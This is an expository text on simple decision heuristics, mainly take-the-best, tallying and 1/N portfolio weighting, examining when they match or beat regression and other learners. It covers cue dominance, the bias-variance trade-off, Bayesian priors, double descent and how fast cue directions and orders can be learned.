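Tallying suits the opposite kind of environment from one with noncompensatory weights. It never contradicts the linear rule if a bare majority made up of the lightest cues outweighs all the others. With five binary cues, the three smallest weights must together exceed the two largest. With four cues, the two smallest must together exceed the largest, because the narrowest majority is two cues against one, with the fourth tied. The weights 5, 4, 4 and 3 pass this test, since 4 + 3 is more than 5. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 fail it, so tallying will make mistakes there even though it was right about A and B. For example, it would choose (0, 0, 1, 1) over (1, 0, 0, 0), while the linear rule would choose (1, 0, 0, 0) by 4 to 3.

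Tallying's bigger weakness is its many ties. In Hogarth and Karelaia's three-cue case, it ties on six of the 28 pairs. Even when the weights are compensatory and tallying makes no outright mistakes, guessing on these pairs lowers its expected accuracy to 89%, compared with 96% for take-the-best. A hybrid that tallies first and uses take-the-best to break ties gets all 28 right. With four and five cues, take-the-best did best when the weights were noncompensatory or close to it, and hybrids, rather than pure tallying, did best when the weights were most nearly equal. The hybrid needs the same knowledge of cue order as take-the-best.

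### Cues that repeat one another

Cues are redundant when they tend to agree, so an agent that knows one of them learns little from the others. In a second model, Baucells and colleagues assumed that some objects are good overall and others bad, and that a good object is more likely to be positive on each cue. With ten cues, each positive half the time overall, a correlation of 0.5 between any two cues raises the chance that one object dominates the other, or that they are identical, from 11% to about 64%. Later cues rarely disagree with earlier ones, so ignoring them rarely changes the choice.

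Redundant cues can also make tallying less accurate. Suppose an employer compares two job candidates by a work sample and by their school marks in mathematics, physics and statistics. If the three marks mostly reflect the same ability, tallying counts that ability three times, and the marks can outweigh the work sample even if it is the best single predictor. In that case, take-the-best would check the work sample first and use it alone if the candidates' samples differed in quality.

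Still, take-the-best is not always the most accurate rule when cues are redundant. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, found that when cues depend on one another, take-the-best tends to be more accurate than tallying but can also be less accurate. Hogarth and Karelaia add that take-the-best does well even when the cues are uncorrelated, and that its accuracy depends on how often the pairs it gets wrong occur. In one of their constructed examples, with compensatory weights, 2 of 16 objects have the cue profile (1, 0, 0) and 6 have (0, 1, 1). This creates 12 pairs that take-the-best gets wrong, compared with four if the objects were spread evenly across the profiles, and its expected accuracy falls to 80%.

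### How often the conditions hold

Şimşek measured how common these structures are in 51 data sets from fields including biology, economics, medicine and sport. The data sets had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. Şimşek rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1, and made a second version of the data in which each numerical attribute was split at its median to make it binary. Şimşek fitted the linear rule using a regression that penalises large weights, and tested it on pairs of objects not used in the fitting. The table gives averages across the data sets.

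| | Original values | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which one object dominates, or the two are equivalent | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs in which one object cumulatively dominates, or the two are equivalent | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs in which the first cue that differs gives the linear rule's choice | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of deciding on that cue, as a share of the linear rule's accuracy | 93.5% | 97.6% |

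Noncompensatory weights were much rarer. In the binary data, only 17% of the fitted linear rules had them on average, and in 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% did. Yet deciding on the first cue that differed gave the same choice as the linear rule in 93% of pairs. Steeply falling weights, the best-known explanation for the success of take-the-best, therefore account for only a small part of it. Most of the agreement arises because the objects' cue values and the order of the weights are usually enough to determine the linear rule's choice.

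Splitting the cues at the median makes the simple rule look better partly because it makes the linear rule less accurate. The linear rule was right in 79% of pairs with the original values and in 74% with binary ones. The simple rule falls further behind on the original values, where the linear rule can use the full numbers. Two objects rarely have the same value on a numerical cue, so the simple rule nearly always decides on the first cue alone. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* likewise links the frequency of cumulative dominance to binary attributes. For an engineer whose data are numerical, the first column is the relevant one.

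The simple rule's performance also varied widely around these averages. In one of the original data sets, it was only 51% as accurate as the linear rule, no better than guessing, and in another it was about 11% more accurate. People chose most of the attributes in such data sets because they thought them relevant, so the figures may not apply to a machine that has to pick its cues from thousands of raw measurements.

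Hogarth and Karelaia's analysis also weakens the case for take-the-best. They examined 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used, all of which are among Şimşek's 51. Using at most five binary cues per data set, they counted the pairs in which one object dominates the other or both have identical cue values. Every rule they considered makes the same choice, or the same guess, in such pairs. These made up 39% to 96% of all pairs, averaging 67%, so the rules could differ on only about a third of the decisions.

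They then tested a deliberately naive strategy, which chooses the dominant object if there is one and guesses otherwise. On pairs not used for fitting, it was at most 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the other rules, including take-the-best. When take-the-best does well in data of this kind, much of its accuracy comes from knowing which way each cue points. The order of the cues and the stopping rule add a little more.

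### Whether "fit" is circular

If a heuristic counts as fitting an environment only because it did well there, then "a heuristic does well where it fits" is true by definition and can't help anyone choose a rule in advance. This is a serious objection to loose uses of ecological rationality, such as explaining after a contest that the winner must have matched its environment.

The conditions above can be checked without knowing the heuristic's results, because they refer only to weights and cue values. Şimşek gives the example of choosing which of two houses will bring the higher return in ten years, given their location, age, lot size and living space. A buyer who knows whether each attribute raises or lowers the return can check whether one house dominates the other ten years before anyone can know the returns.

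A related objection is that noncompensatory weights matter only for fitting known data, not for predicting new cases. Şimşek replies that the proofs hold for any linear rule, however it was trained, and for any pair of objects, including new ones. That is correct, but it shows only that the heuristic will match the linear rule on new cases, not that the linear rule predicts them well. Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how accurate the rules should be from the cue profiles alone, assuming a criterion without noise, and most of their predictions were about 20 points too high.

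Some descriptions of environments come closer to being circular. Hogarth and Karelaia call a set of objects "TTB-friendly" if take-the-best would make fewer errors on it than on an even spread of objects. They can calculate this without knowing the criterion, so the label isn't entirely circular, but it measures little more than the rule's expected errors. The list of relevant properties is also long. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, name uncertainty, sample size, the number of alternatives, the spread of outcomes, the shape of the relation between cues and criterion, weights, redundancy and dominance. With so many properties, a researcher can nearly always find one that explains a result afterwards. Naming and measuring the property before running the comparison guards against this.

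The conditions differ greatly in how much an agent must know to check them. To check for dominance, it needs only the direction of each cue. To check for cumulative dominance, it also needs the order of the weights, which it usually has to learn. To check for noncompensatoriness, it needs the weights themselves, and an agent that has estimated those could simply use the linear rule. Checking for noncompensatoriness therefore makes sense mainly for a designer who can fit the linear rule once, on a large computer, and then install a simpler rule in a device that must be fast or must limit how many cues it looks up.

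Take-the-best also loses accuracy when it checks cues in the wrong order. With three cues and noncompensatory weights, it gets all 28 of Hogarth and Karelaia's pairs right if it checks the cues in the correct order. In reverse order it gets 20 right, or 71%, which is worse than the 84% expected from the naive strategy. An agent that is unsure of the order is better off tallying, which on average also beats take-the-best with a random order.

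An agent also can't run these checks at every decision and stay frugal. To establish that one object cumulatively dominates another, it has to look up every cue, whereas take-the-best might have stopped after one. The checks can still be worthwhile if they let the agent discard options before a more demanding calculation, as *Bounded Rationality for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes for moves in Tetris. Otherwise the agent has to measure how often the condition holds in a sample and then trust the rule. Once it knows the cue directions and their order, it can do this with cases whose criterion value is unknown, which are usually much easier to collect. It can't skip the measurement, because the share of pairs settled by cumulative dominance ranged from 11% to 94% across Şimşek's original data sets.

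## Why ignoring information can reduce error

A heuristic is most likely to beat a complex rule when the complex rule has learned from few cases. The bias-variance decomposition shows why by separating error due to the small sample (variance) from error due to the rule's assumptions (bias).

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose an agent learns to predict a quantity y from some cues. Let h be the true average of y for objects with those cue values, and ŷ the agent's prediction. A different training sample would have led to a different prediction, so let m be the average prediction over all possible samples of the same size. Then

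E[(y − ŷ)²] = (m − h)² + E[(ŷ − m)²] + E[(y − h)²]

where E stands for the average over training samples and new cases. The equation follows from writing the error y − ŷ as (y − h) + (h − m) + (m − ŷ) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero.

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over all samples, because the method's fixed assumptions prevent it from matching the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes between samples. The third is noise, the scatter of y around its true average, which no method can remove.

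Suppose a delivery robot has to estimate the average wait for a lift. The true average is 10 minutes, and individual waits have a variance of 4. If the robot always guesses 10.5 minutes, its estimate has a bias of 0.5 but no variance, because it ignores the data, so its squared error is 0.25. The mean of n observed waits has no bias but a variance of 4/n, so its expected squared error is 1 after four observations, 0.25 after 16 and 0.04 after 100. The fixed guess therefore has the lower expected error when there are fewer than 16 observations. If the robot has to predict the next individual wait instead, noise adds 4 to both expected errors and their order stays the same.

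The guess does better only because it is close to the truth. If it were off by 2, two observations would be enough to do better.

The same thing happens when models differ in flexibility. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, fitted polynomials to London's daily temperatures in the year 2000, using random samples of 30 days. Polynomials of higher degree can bend more, so they fitted the 30 days better. But as the degree increased, the error on the other days first fell and then rose, and degree 4 predicted best. They then made up a location whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 one, even though the degree-10 polynomial can match that curve and the degree-2 one can't. The degree-10 polynomial had no bias, but it bent to follow the noise in each sample.

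The bias-variance decomposition holds exactly for squared error. In a paired comparison, the answer is either right or wrong, so a poor estimate does no harm if it still puts the objects in the right order. For example, halving every weight in a linear rule makes its estimates heavily biased but doesn't change its choices. Some kinds of bias are therefore harmless in comparisons, while variance does harm whenever it reverses the order of two objects.

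### Take-the-best against more flexible learners

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression on 20 tasks, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases best, but both heuristics were more accurate on average on new cases. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods looked up 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group described the comparison to audiences before revealing the result, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

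Regression predicts poorly from small samples, so in 2003 the psychologist Nick Chater and three colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods: a three-layer neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. The task was to judge which of two German cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat all the other methods when they trained on up to 40% of the cities, but lost when they trained on more. However, Chater's team tested each method on all the cities, including those it had trained on, which favours methods that memorise. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on cities they had not trained on, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

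Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, ran a wider comparison using 83 cities with nine binary cues each. They trained each method on all pairs within a random sample of cities and tested it on all pairs of the remaining cities, repeating this 5,000 times for each sample size. They compared take-the-best with logistic regression, a single-layer neural network, decision trees, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the answer of the most similar known case), a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin) and a variant of take-the-best. Take-the-best was the most accurate at nearly all sample sizes.

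Greedy take-the-best is the most informative rival to ordinary take-the-best because it differs in only one step. Ordinary take-the-best calculates each cue's validity from all training pairs on which the cue differs. The greedy version picks the best cue, sets aside the pairs that this cue decides, recalculates the validity of the remaining cues on the pairs that are left, and repeats. It therefore accounts for how the cues depend on one another, and it provably fits the training data better. Both versions produce an ordered list of cues with a direction for each, so they have the same number of parameters, and a general preference for models with few parameters can't explain why ordinary take-the-best predicts better.

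Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the reduction in error to lower variance, and tested this in two artificial environments where they knew the true relation between cues and criterion. In the first, the cues are the digits of a binary number and the criterion is the number's size. The weights are noncompensatory, since each digit is worth more than all later digits together, so take-the-best has no bias. Yet it did worse than the greedy version of take-the-best.

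This happens because the validities are hard to estimate. With six digits, the object whose last digit is 1 is larger in 528 of the 1,024 pairs that differ in that digit, so the last cue has a validity of only 52%. A small sample can easily make that cue seem to point the other way. The greedy version uses the last digit only in pairs whose earlier digits are equal, where the object with a 1 is always larger.

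In the second environment, 33 objects form a ladder. The lowest is negative on all 32 cues, and each step up adds one positive cue. Every cue has a validity of 100%, so take-the-best learns the correct direction of any cue that separates at least two training objects, and the order of the cues doesn't matter. The greedy version stops learning once its cues decide every pair of training objects. With ten training objects, that takes at most nine cues, so it learns nothing about the other 23 or more. Take-the-best was clearly more accurate. Bias hardly mattered in either environment, and the difference in accuracy came from variance.

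Noncompensatory weights, one of the conditions in the previous section, guarantee that take-the-best can represent the right choices once it has the cue order, but not that it will learn the order from a few cases. Brighton and Gigerenzer say that earlier research on heuristics, including their own group's, suffered from the "bias bias", a tendency to prefer models with low bias while giving little or no consideration to variance.

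Managers who want to know which customers are still active often use a hiatus rule, which treats a customer as lost after, say, nine months without a purchase. Marketing researchers have a much more elaborate model that estimates how often customers buy and when they drop out. In a test on data from an airline and from clothing and music retailers, the managers' rule was right about 77% of airline customers, 83% of clothing customers and 77% of music customers, compared with 74%, 75% and 77% for the model. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the model had 40 weeks of data, while the managers had years of experience from which to choose their cut-off.

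The German cities data set is also a narrow basis for a general claim, and Gigerenzer's group had been using it since 1996. None of the six competing methods was ridge regression, the standard way to make a regression less sensitive to small samples. Brighton had found a similar pattern in 20 data sets, and the next section discusses a later, broader study of 63.

### Equal portfolio weights

An investor who divides money among N assets can put 1/N into each. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for the mean–variance portfolio, which is better in theory because it gives the highest expected return for a given level of risk. Calculating it requires the expected return of every asset, the variance of each return and the correlation between every pair. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used the 1/N rule for his own retirement savings.

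The investor has to estimate those quantities from past returns, and small errors in them can produce absurd portfolios. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a paper that a finance journal published in 2009, give an example with two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. With equal volatilities, the optimal weights are proportional to

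9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, and dividing each by that sum gives 635% and −535%. Because of an error of one percentage point, the investor is supposed to borrow and sell more than five times his wealth in one asset to buy the other.

DeMiguel and colleagues compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of the models were designed to limit the effect of estimation error. At each date, the researchers typically fitted each model to the previous 120 months of returns, used it to choose a portfolio and recorded the portfolio's return the next month. They measured the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio) and the amount of trading. No model was consistently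 better than 1/N on any of these measures.

They also calculated how much data the basic mean–variance model would need before its expected certainty-equivalent return exceeded that of 1/N. With values typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months for 50. Models that correct for estimation error also needed very long records. Optimising does better than equal weighting when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than the equally weighted one.

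The 6,000-month figure applies to the plainest version of the optimiser, with 50 assets, and would be different in another market. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular retelling that turns it into "about five hundred years" and suggests that investors can switch to the optimiser in the year 2500, but points out that the academic record is messier. DeMiguel and colleagues said that they meant 1/N only as a benchmark and were not advocating it as a strategy.

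Many researchers have since looked for strategies that beat the benchmark. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study on six of the data sets, extended to 2023. Again no strategy significantly beat equal weights across all data sets and measures, but more strategies than in the original study beat them in some data sets. In a set of ten industry portfolios and the US market, the basic mean–variance portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 when they fitted and scored it on the same data. On new months its ratio fell to 0.06, against 0.22 for equal weights. In a set of 24 portfolios, most of them sorted by company size and by the ratio of book to market value, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on new months, against 0.19 for equal weights, but its certainty-equivalent return was still lower than that of equal weights.

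Results this uneven let researchers choose data sets that favour their method. Li argues that such selection has made optimisation look better than it is, and finds that the Markowitz rules under study significantly beat 1/N in no more than 10% of data sets. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for a compromise in which the investor uses each asset's volatility but ignores the correlations. Gelmini and Uberti tested a related strategy that gives each asset an equal share of the total risk. It beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio more often than any other strategy did, though usually by very little.

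### Heuristics as extreme priors

In the lift example, the robot can also use a weighted average of the guess and the mean, with weight λ on the guess and 1 − λ on the mean. The expected squared error of this average is λ² × 0.25 + (1 − λ)² × 4/n.

| Observations | Guess only | Mean only | Half and half | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
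| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The best mix beats both extremes in every row. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) makes this argument about heuristics. A prior is what the agent assumes before seeing the data, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to change. The paper proves that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of a Bayesian regression as its prior becomes infinitely strong.

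Their first model starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

(squared error on the training data) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalty θ pulls the weights towards zero. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior under which each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η, and a smaller η means a larger θ. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the direction of every cue, so they cut each bell curve off at zero and keep only the half with the right sign.

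As η shrinks, the data have less influence on the weights, and in the limit each weight has the same expected size, about 0.8η. All the weights approach zero, but a paired comparison depends only on their ratios, which approach one. The limiting rule is therefore tallying, which weights all cues equally.

Take-the-best comes from a second model, which also learns the cue directions. With m cues, it makes m copies of the criterion and predicts each copy from all the cues. Each cue has one direct weight, to its own copy, and m − 1 cross-weights to the others. The prior penalises only the cross-weights. Without a penalty, every copy gets the same weights as in ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, the cross-weights vanish, each copy depends only on its own cue, and the direct weight becomes a rescaled version of the cue's validity. If the agent decides by the copy with the largest predicted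 value, ignoring sign, it follows the most valid cue on which the objects differ, as take-the-best does. If it counts how many copies favour each object, it is tallying. The stronger the prior, the less the model uses the correlations between cues.

Parpart and colleagues ran both models on 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used to show the strength of heuristics. In all 20, an intermediate prior predicted better than both the heuristic and ordinary regression. For the first model, this held at every training sample size. They conclude that heuristics do well because their assumptions roughly match the environment, and that ignoring information is "rarely, if ever optimal".

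In the first model, ordinary regression beat tallying when the cue directions were given in advance. The less-is-more effect returned only when the methods had to learn the directions from the sample, because regression then sometimes gave a cue the wrong sign. These errors explain some of the heuristics' earlier advantage.

The proofs are sound, but the test result doesn't show that an agent could pick the best prior strength. Parpart and colleagues measured accuracy on the test cases for a range of strengths, and an intermediate one was always best. An agent has to pick the strength before it sees those cases. In the lift example, the best λ depends on how wrong the guess is, which the robot doesn't know. With four observations, a half-and-half mix is worse than the guess alone.

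Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, partly solved this by pulling the weights towards the heuristic's solution instead of towards zero. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs, their models stayed accurate at every penalty they tried, because even a large penalty only turned the model into a sensible heuristic. Ridge regression fell to chance under a large penalty in the data set they show in detail. Pulling the weights towards a shuffled version of the regression solution didn't work either, so the content of the prior matters.

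Researchers who side with Gigerenzer reply that the Bayesian reading changes the problem. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for an Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) use simple heuristics in a household assistant. They object that the Bayesian reading covers only basic heuristics in simple domains and makes strong assumptions about known states and outcomes. In the uncertain situations that interest them, nobody can list the possible states, so nobody can write down the correct prior.

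This is a good reply to the general claim that using all the information is always best, which holds only for a correctly specified model, as Parpart and colleagues themselves state. It is a poor reply to their test results, which don't depend on having the correct prior and come from the same data sets that supporters of heuristics cite. Rejecting those data sets as too tidy would also rule them out as evidence for take-the-best.

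Portfolio selection is better evidence for Fu and Sridharan's side. The next month's returns may not resemble those of the last ten years, and intermediate methods, including Bayesian ones that shrink the estimates, have not consistently beaten 1/N. How well an intermediate prior does may therefore depend on whether the future resembles the past.

An intermediate model also lacks the other benefit of a heuristic, because it has to look up every cue for every decision, while take-the-best looks up two or three. If each lookup uses a machine's resources, fewer lookups may justify a small loss of accuracy, but that is the ordinary trade-off between accuracy and effort, not a less-is-more effect.

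### Networks with more parameters than data

Fu and Sridharan also argue that modern AI systems tend to have high variance because they have many adjustable parameters, and so do badly in novel situations, where heuristics do better. Deep learning has made the claim about variance hard to defend as a general rule. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks memorised nearly all the labels. Networks that flexible would be expected to overfit badly, but the same kinds of network recognised new photographs well when trained on the true labels.

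As a model gains parameters, its error on new cases falls and then rises, as it did for the London polynomials. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training case exactly. With still more parameters, it often falls again, sometimes below its first minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

Linear regression shows the effect too. Suppose an agent has n = 30 training cases, p independent cues that each follow a standard normal distribution, and noise with a variance of 1. When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training cases exactly, and the agent takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same solution. Noise in the training cases adds an expected error of p/(n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1.

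| Cues (p) | Error due to noise in 30 training cases |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 6.25 |
| 28 | 28 |
| 32 | 30 |
| 40 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 0.11 |

With 28 or 32 cues, the agent has almost no choice of weights and needs extreme ones to fit the noise, like the investor with 635% in one asset. With 300 cues, it can fit the noise with many small weights, each of which adds little error to a new prediction.

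Here the rule with 300 weights is less affected by noise than the rule with ten, so a model with fewer parameters is not always safer. Brighton and Gigerenzer had already acknowledged part of this point in 2015, noting that adding complexity can reduce variance, for instance by averaging the forecasts of several models. They had learned from the greedy version of take-the-best that counting parameters was not enough.

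The decomposition into bias, variance and noise still holds, because it is algebra. Double descent shows only that variance need not keep rising as parameters are added. Variance falls in the table because the agent is biased toward small weights. With 300 cues and 30 cases, it keeps on average only a tenth of each true weight. If all 300 cues are independent and matter about equally, its predictions will be hardly better than a constant. The same bias can work very well if the cues largely repeat one another, so that a few strong patterns carry most of the information.

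Andrew Gordon Wilson gives a general version of this explanation in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson argues that soft inductive biases explain double descent, and that it is neither unique to neural networks nor at odds with older theory. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one solution to another when both fit the data. A hard bias rules solutions out, as when a modeller allows only polynomials of degree 3. A soft bias allows a flexible model but favours the simpler solutions that fit. For the London temperatures, this would mean a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The curve stays smooth when the data are few and bends when many observations support it.

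In these terms, take-the-best and tallying are hard biases, and the intermediate models of Parpart and colleagues are soft ones. Enough data can correct a soft bias, whereas tallying still gives every cue the same weight after a million cases. Wilson's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that heuristics are the most accurate choice when data are plentiful. It gives no reason to expect a large network to be more accurate when it learns from a few dozen cities with nine cues each, unless its soft biases happen to suit those data.

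Every prediction method has to make some assumptions. Brighton and Gigerenzer cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two prediction methods are equally accurate on average across all possible problems. One method can therefore do better than another only on problems that fit its assumptions. An engineer can supply those assumptions by deleting cues, fixing the weights or adding a penalty, and a network trained on many related tasks can learn them, as a later section describes.

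## How quickly heuristics can be learned, and how accurate they are

Heuristics ignore much of the available information, but an agent must learn something before it can use most of them. Tallying needs the direction of each cue, and take-the-best needs the directions and the order in which to check the cues. A fast-and-frugal tree also needs its exits, and for a numerical cue it needs a cut-off, such as the breathing rate at which a paramedic decides that someone needs immediate treatment. Comparisons don't need cut-offs, because the agent only has to see which of the two objects has the higher value.

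Nine cues allow 18 candidate single-cue rules (nine cues with two directions each), 2⁹ = 512 versions of tallying, and 2⁹ × 9! = 185,794,560 lexicographic rules. Lexicographic rules, which include take-the-best, go through the cues in some order and decide on the first one that differs between the options.

A designer can choose the exits of a short decision tree by trying every arrangement on past cases and keeping the one whose misses and false alarms do the least harm. This works only if the cases include enough of both classes, which the Afghan checkpoint records did not. Şimşek and Buckmann worked out how fast an agent can learn the directions and order of cues.

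### Learning a cue's direction

Take a cue with validity p, and an agent that doesn't know whether a high cue value speaks for an object or against it. The agent looks at n pairs whose cue and criterion values both differ. It adopts the direction that most of the pairs support, and tosses a coin if they split evenly. Its chance of finding the right direction is

e₁ = P(more than half of the n pairs support it) + ½·P(exactly half do)

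where the number of supporting pairs follows a binomial distribution. On a new pair, the cue is then right with probability p if the direction is right, and with probability 1 − p if it is wrong:

e₂ = p·e₁ + (1 − p)(1 − e₁)

With p = 0.75, one example gives e₁ = 0.75 and e₂ = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. After three examples the direction is right if at least two support it, so e₁ = 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844 and e₂ = 0.672. A second example leaves e₁ and e₂ the same as after one. It either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and the coin flip that breaks the tie is as likely to replace a right direction with a wrong one as the reverse. The same is true of adding one example to any odd number.

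Two more examples can overturn the majority only if it rests on a single example. Suppose the agent has seen 2k + 1 of them. A right direction becomes wrong if k + 1 examples support it and the next two both contradict it. A wrong direction becomes right if k examples support the right one and the next two do as well. The gain in e₁ is the chance of the good change minus the chance of the bad one:

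C(2k + 1, k)·(2p − 1)·(p(1 − p))^(k+1)

where C(2k + 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k examples out of 2k + 1. The gain in e₂ is this multiplied by another 2p − 1. As printed, Şimşek and Buckmann's formula lacks the factor C(2k + 1, k), which makes no difference between one and three examples but does afterwards. For p = 0.75, it would put the gain in e₁ from three to five examples at 0.018. Computing e₁ directly gives 0.844 and 0.896, a gain of 0.053, which agrees with the full formula.

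The table shows the accuracy e₂ for three cues.

| Examples | Validity 60% | Validity 75% | Validity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.625 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.672 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.698 | 0.893 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.898 |
| No limit | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.900 |

Agents learn good cues faster than poor ones. Şimşek and Buckmann point out that after a single example the expected accuracy is at least 83% of the most the cue can reach, whatever its validity. This figure overstates how much the agent has learned, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. A cue with a validity of 75% can add 25 percentage points to the accuracy of guessing, but the expected gain after one example is 12.5 points. A cue with a validity of 60% can add 10 points, and the expected gain after seven examples is about 4.

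The examples also have to be informative and independent. A binary cue that is positive for one object in twenty has different values in only 9.5% of random pairs, so an agent needs about 32 random pairs to collect three informative ones. Six objects form 15 pairs, but at most three pairs can be chosen without reusing an object. An agent may not have to learn cue directions from examples, though. People often infer them from causal knowledge or learn them from others, and an engineer can program them into an agent.

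### Learning which cue to check first

Now suppose the agent knows the directions and has to order two cues with validities p and q, where p is larger. It puts first the cue that was right more often in n pairs on which both differ, and tosses a coin if they tie. If e₃ is its chance of ordering them correctly, its accuracy on a new pair is

e₄ = p·e₃ + q·(1 − e₃)

After one example, the agent puts the two cues in the right order with probability ½ + ½(p − q), where p is the higher validity and q the lower. Ordering the cues by coin toss would give 75% accuracy whether the validities are 90% and 60% or 80% and 70%. Three examples raise this to 83.8% in the first case, where the maximum is 90%, but only to 76.0% in the second, where the maximum is 80%. The agent often gets the order wrong in the second case, but the mistake lowers its accuracy on the pairs concerned by only 10 points, compared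 with 30 in the first.

Learning is easiest with two cues, because when there are many, some look good by luck. A useless cue, which is right half of the time, has a 25% chance of being right on all three examples or wrong on all three, so about five of 20 useless cues will look perfectly consistent. A cue with a validity of 80% is right on all three only about half of the time. An engineer who starts with thousands of raw measurements can't expect to find the good ones from three examples.

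### Sixty-three data sets

Şimşek and Buckmann tested the heuristics on 63 data sets with 13 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues, on subjects from biology to transport. Many of the small data sets cover a whole population, such as all 29 islands of the Galápagos. They compared the heuristics with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the cues into a probability, and CART, a standard program from 1984 that grows a decision tree and then prunes it. They trained each method on all pairs within a random half of the objects and tested it on all pairs within the other half.

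| Method | Mean accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single-cue choice | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

The two standard methods are slightly ahead. The small gap between take-the-best and single-cue choice is not very surprising, since take-the-best nearly always decides on its first cue when cues are numerical.

In a second test, Şimşek and Buckmann added training pairs one at a time and used each object only once, so that every pair provided independent information. Tallying was generally the most accurate method in this test with very few examples, although it was the least accurate when the methods trained on half of the objects. The number of candidate rules can't explain tallying's early lead, because single-cue choice has far fewer.

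Suppose five cues each have a validity of 75%, distinguish between the two options in every pair, and make their mistakes independently. After one training pair, each cue has a perfect record in one direction or the other, so take-the-best can only order them at random. It then uses only the first cue and is right 62.5% of the time. Tallying goes with the majority of all five cues and is right 72% of the time. With more training pairs, take-the-best can identify a cue that is better than the rest, if there is one, while tallying can't use that difference because it weights all cues equally.

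If the agent in this example knew from the start which way the five cues point, tallying would be right 90% of the time. That knowledge therefore adds 17 percentage points of accuracy here, more than the difference between any two methods in the table.

A data set with 13 objects yields only six separate pairs, so small data sets drop out of the average learning curve as the number of training pairs grows. The average covers 63 data sets at one training pair, 34 at 20 pairs and 11 at 100, so the right-hand end of the curve describes only the larger data sets.

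This second design also bears on an objection that Michael Dougherty and two colleagues raised in 2008, that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already worked out the cue validities. With 83 German cities and nine cues, that takes 3,403 × 9 = 30,627 comparisons. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a few independent pairs are enough, and 83 cities yield at most 41 of those, or 369 comparisons. The reply is fair as far as computation goes, but a computer can make either number of comparisons almost instantly. A machine is more likely to lack cases whose criterion value it knows.

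### Why the cruder ordering predicts better

Take-the-best orders cues by validity, while the greedy alternative evaluates each cue only on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. A lexicographic rule could also use the cue order that best fits the training pairs, but finding that order is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case.

In a small table with few cues, the best-fitting cue order is easy to compute, so computing power is no reason to avoid it. Which pairs are still undecided depends on which cues came earlier, but not on their order. A program therefore needs to consider only the possible sets of earlier cues, and nine cues have just 512 subsets.

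Searching for the best cue order gains little accuracy over using the greedy or validity order. When earlier researchers fitted lexicographic rules to the German cities data, the best order got 75.8% of the pairs right, the greedy order 75.6%, the validity order 74.2% and a random order 70.0%.

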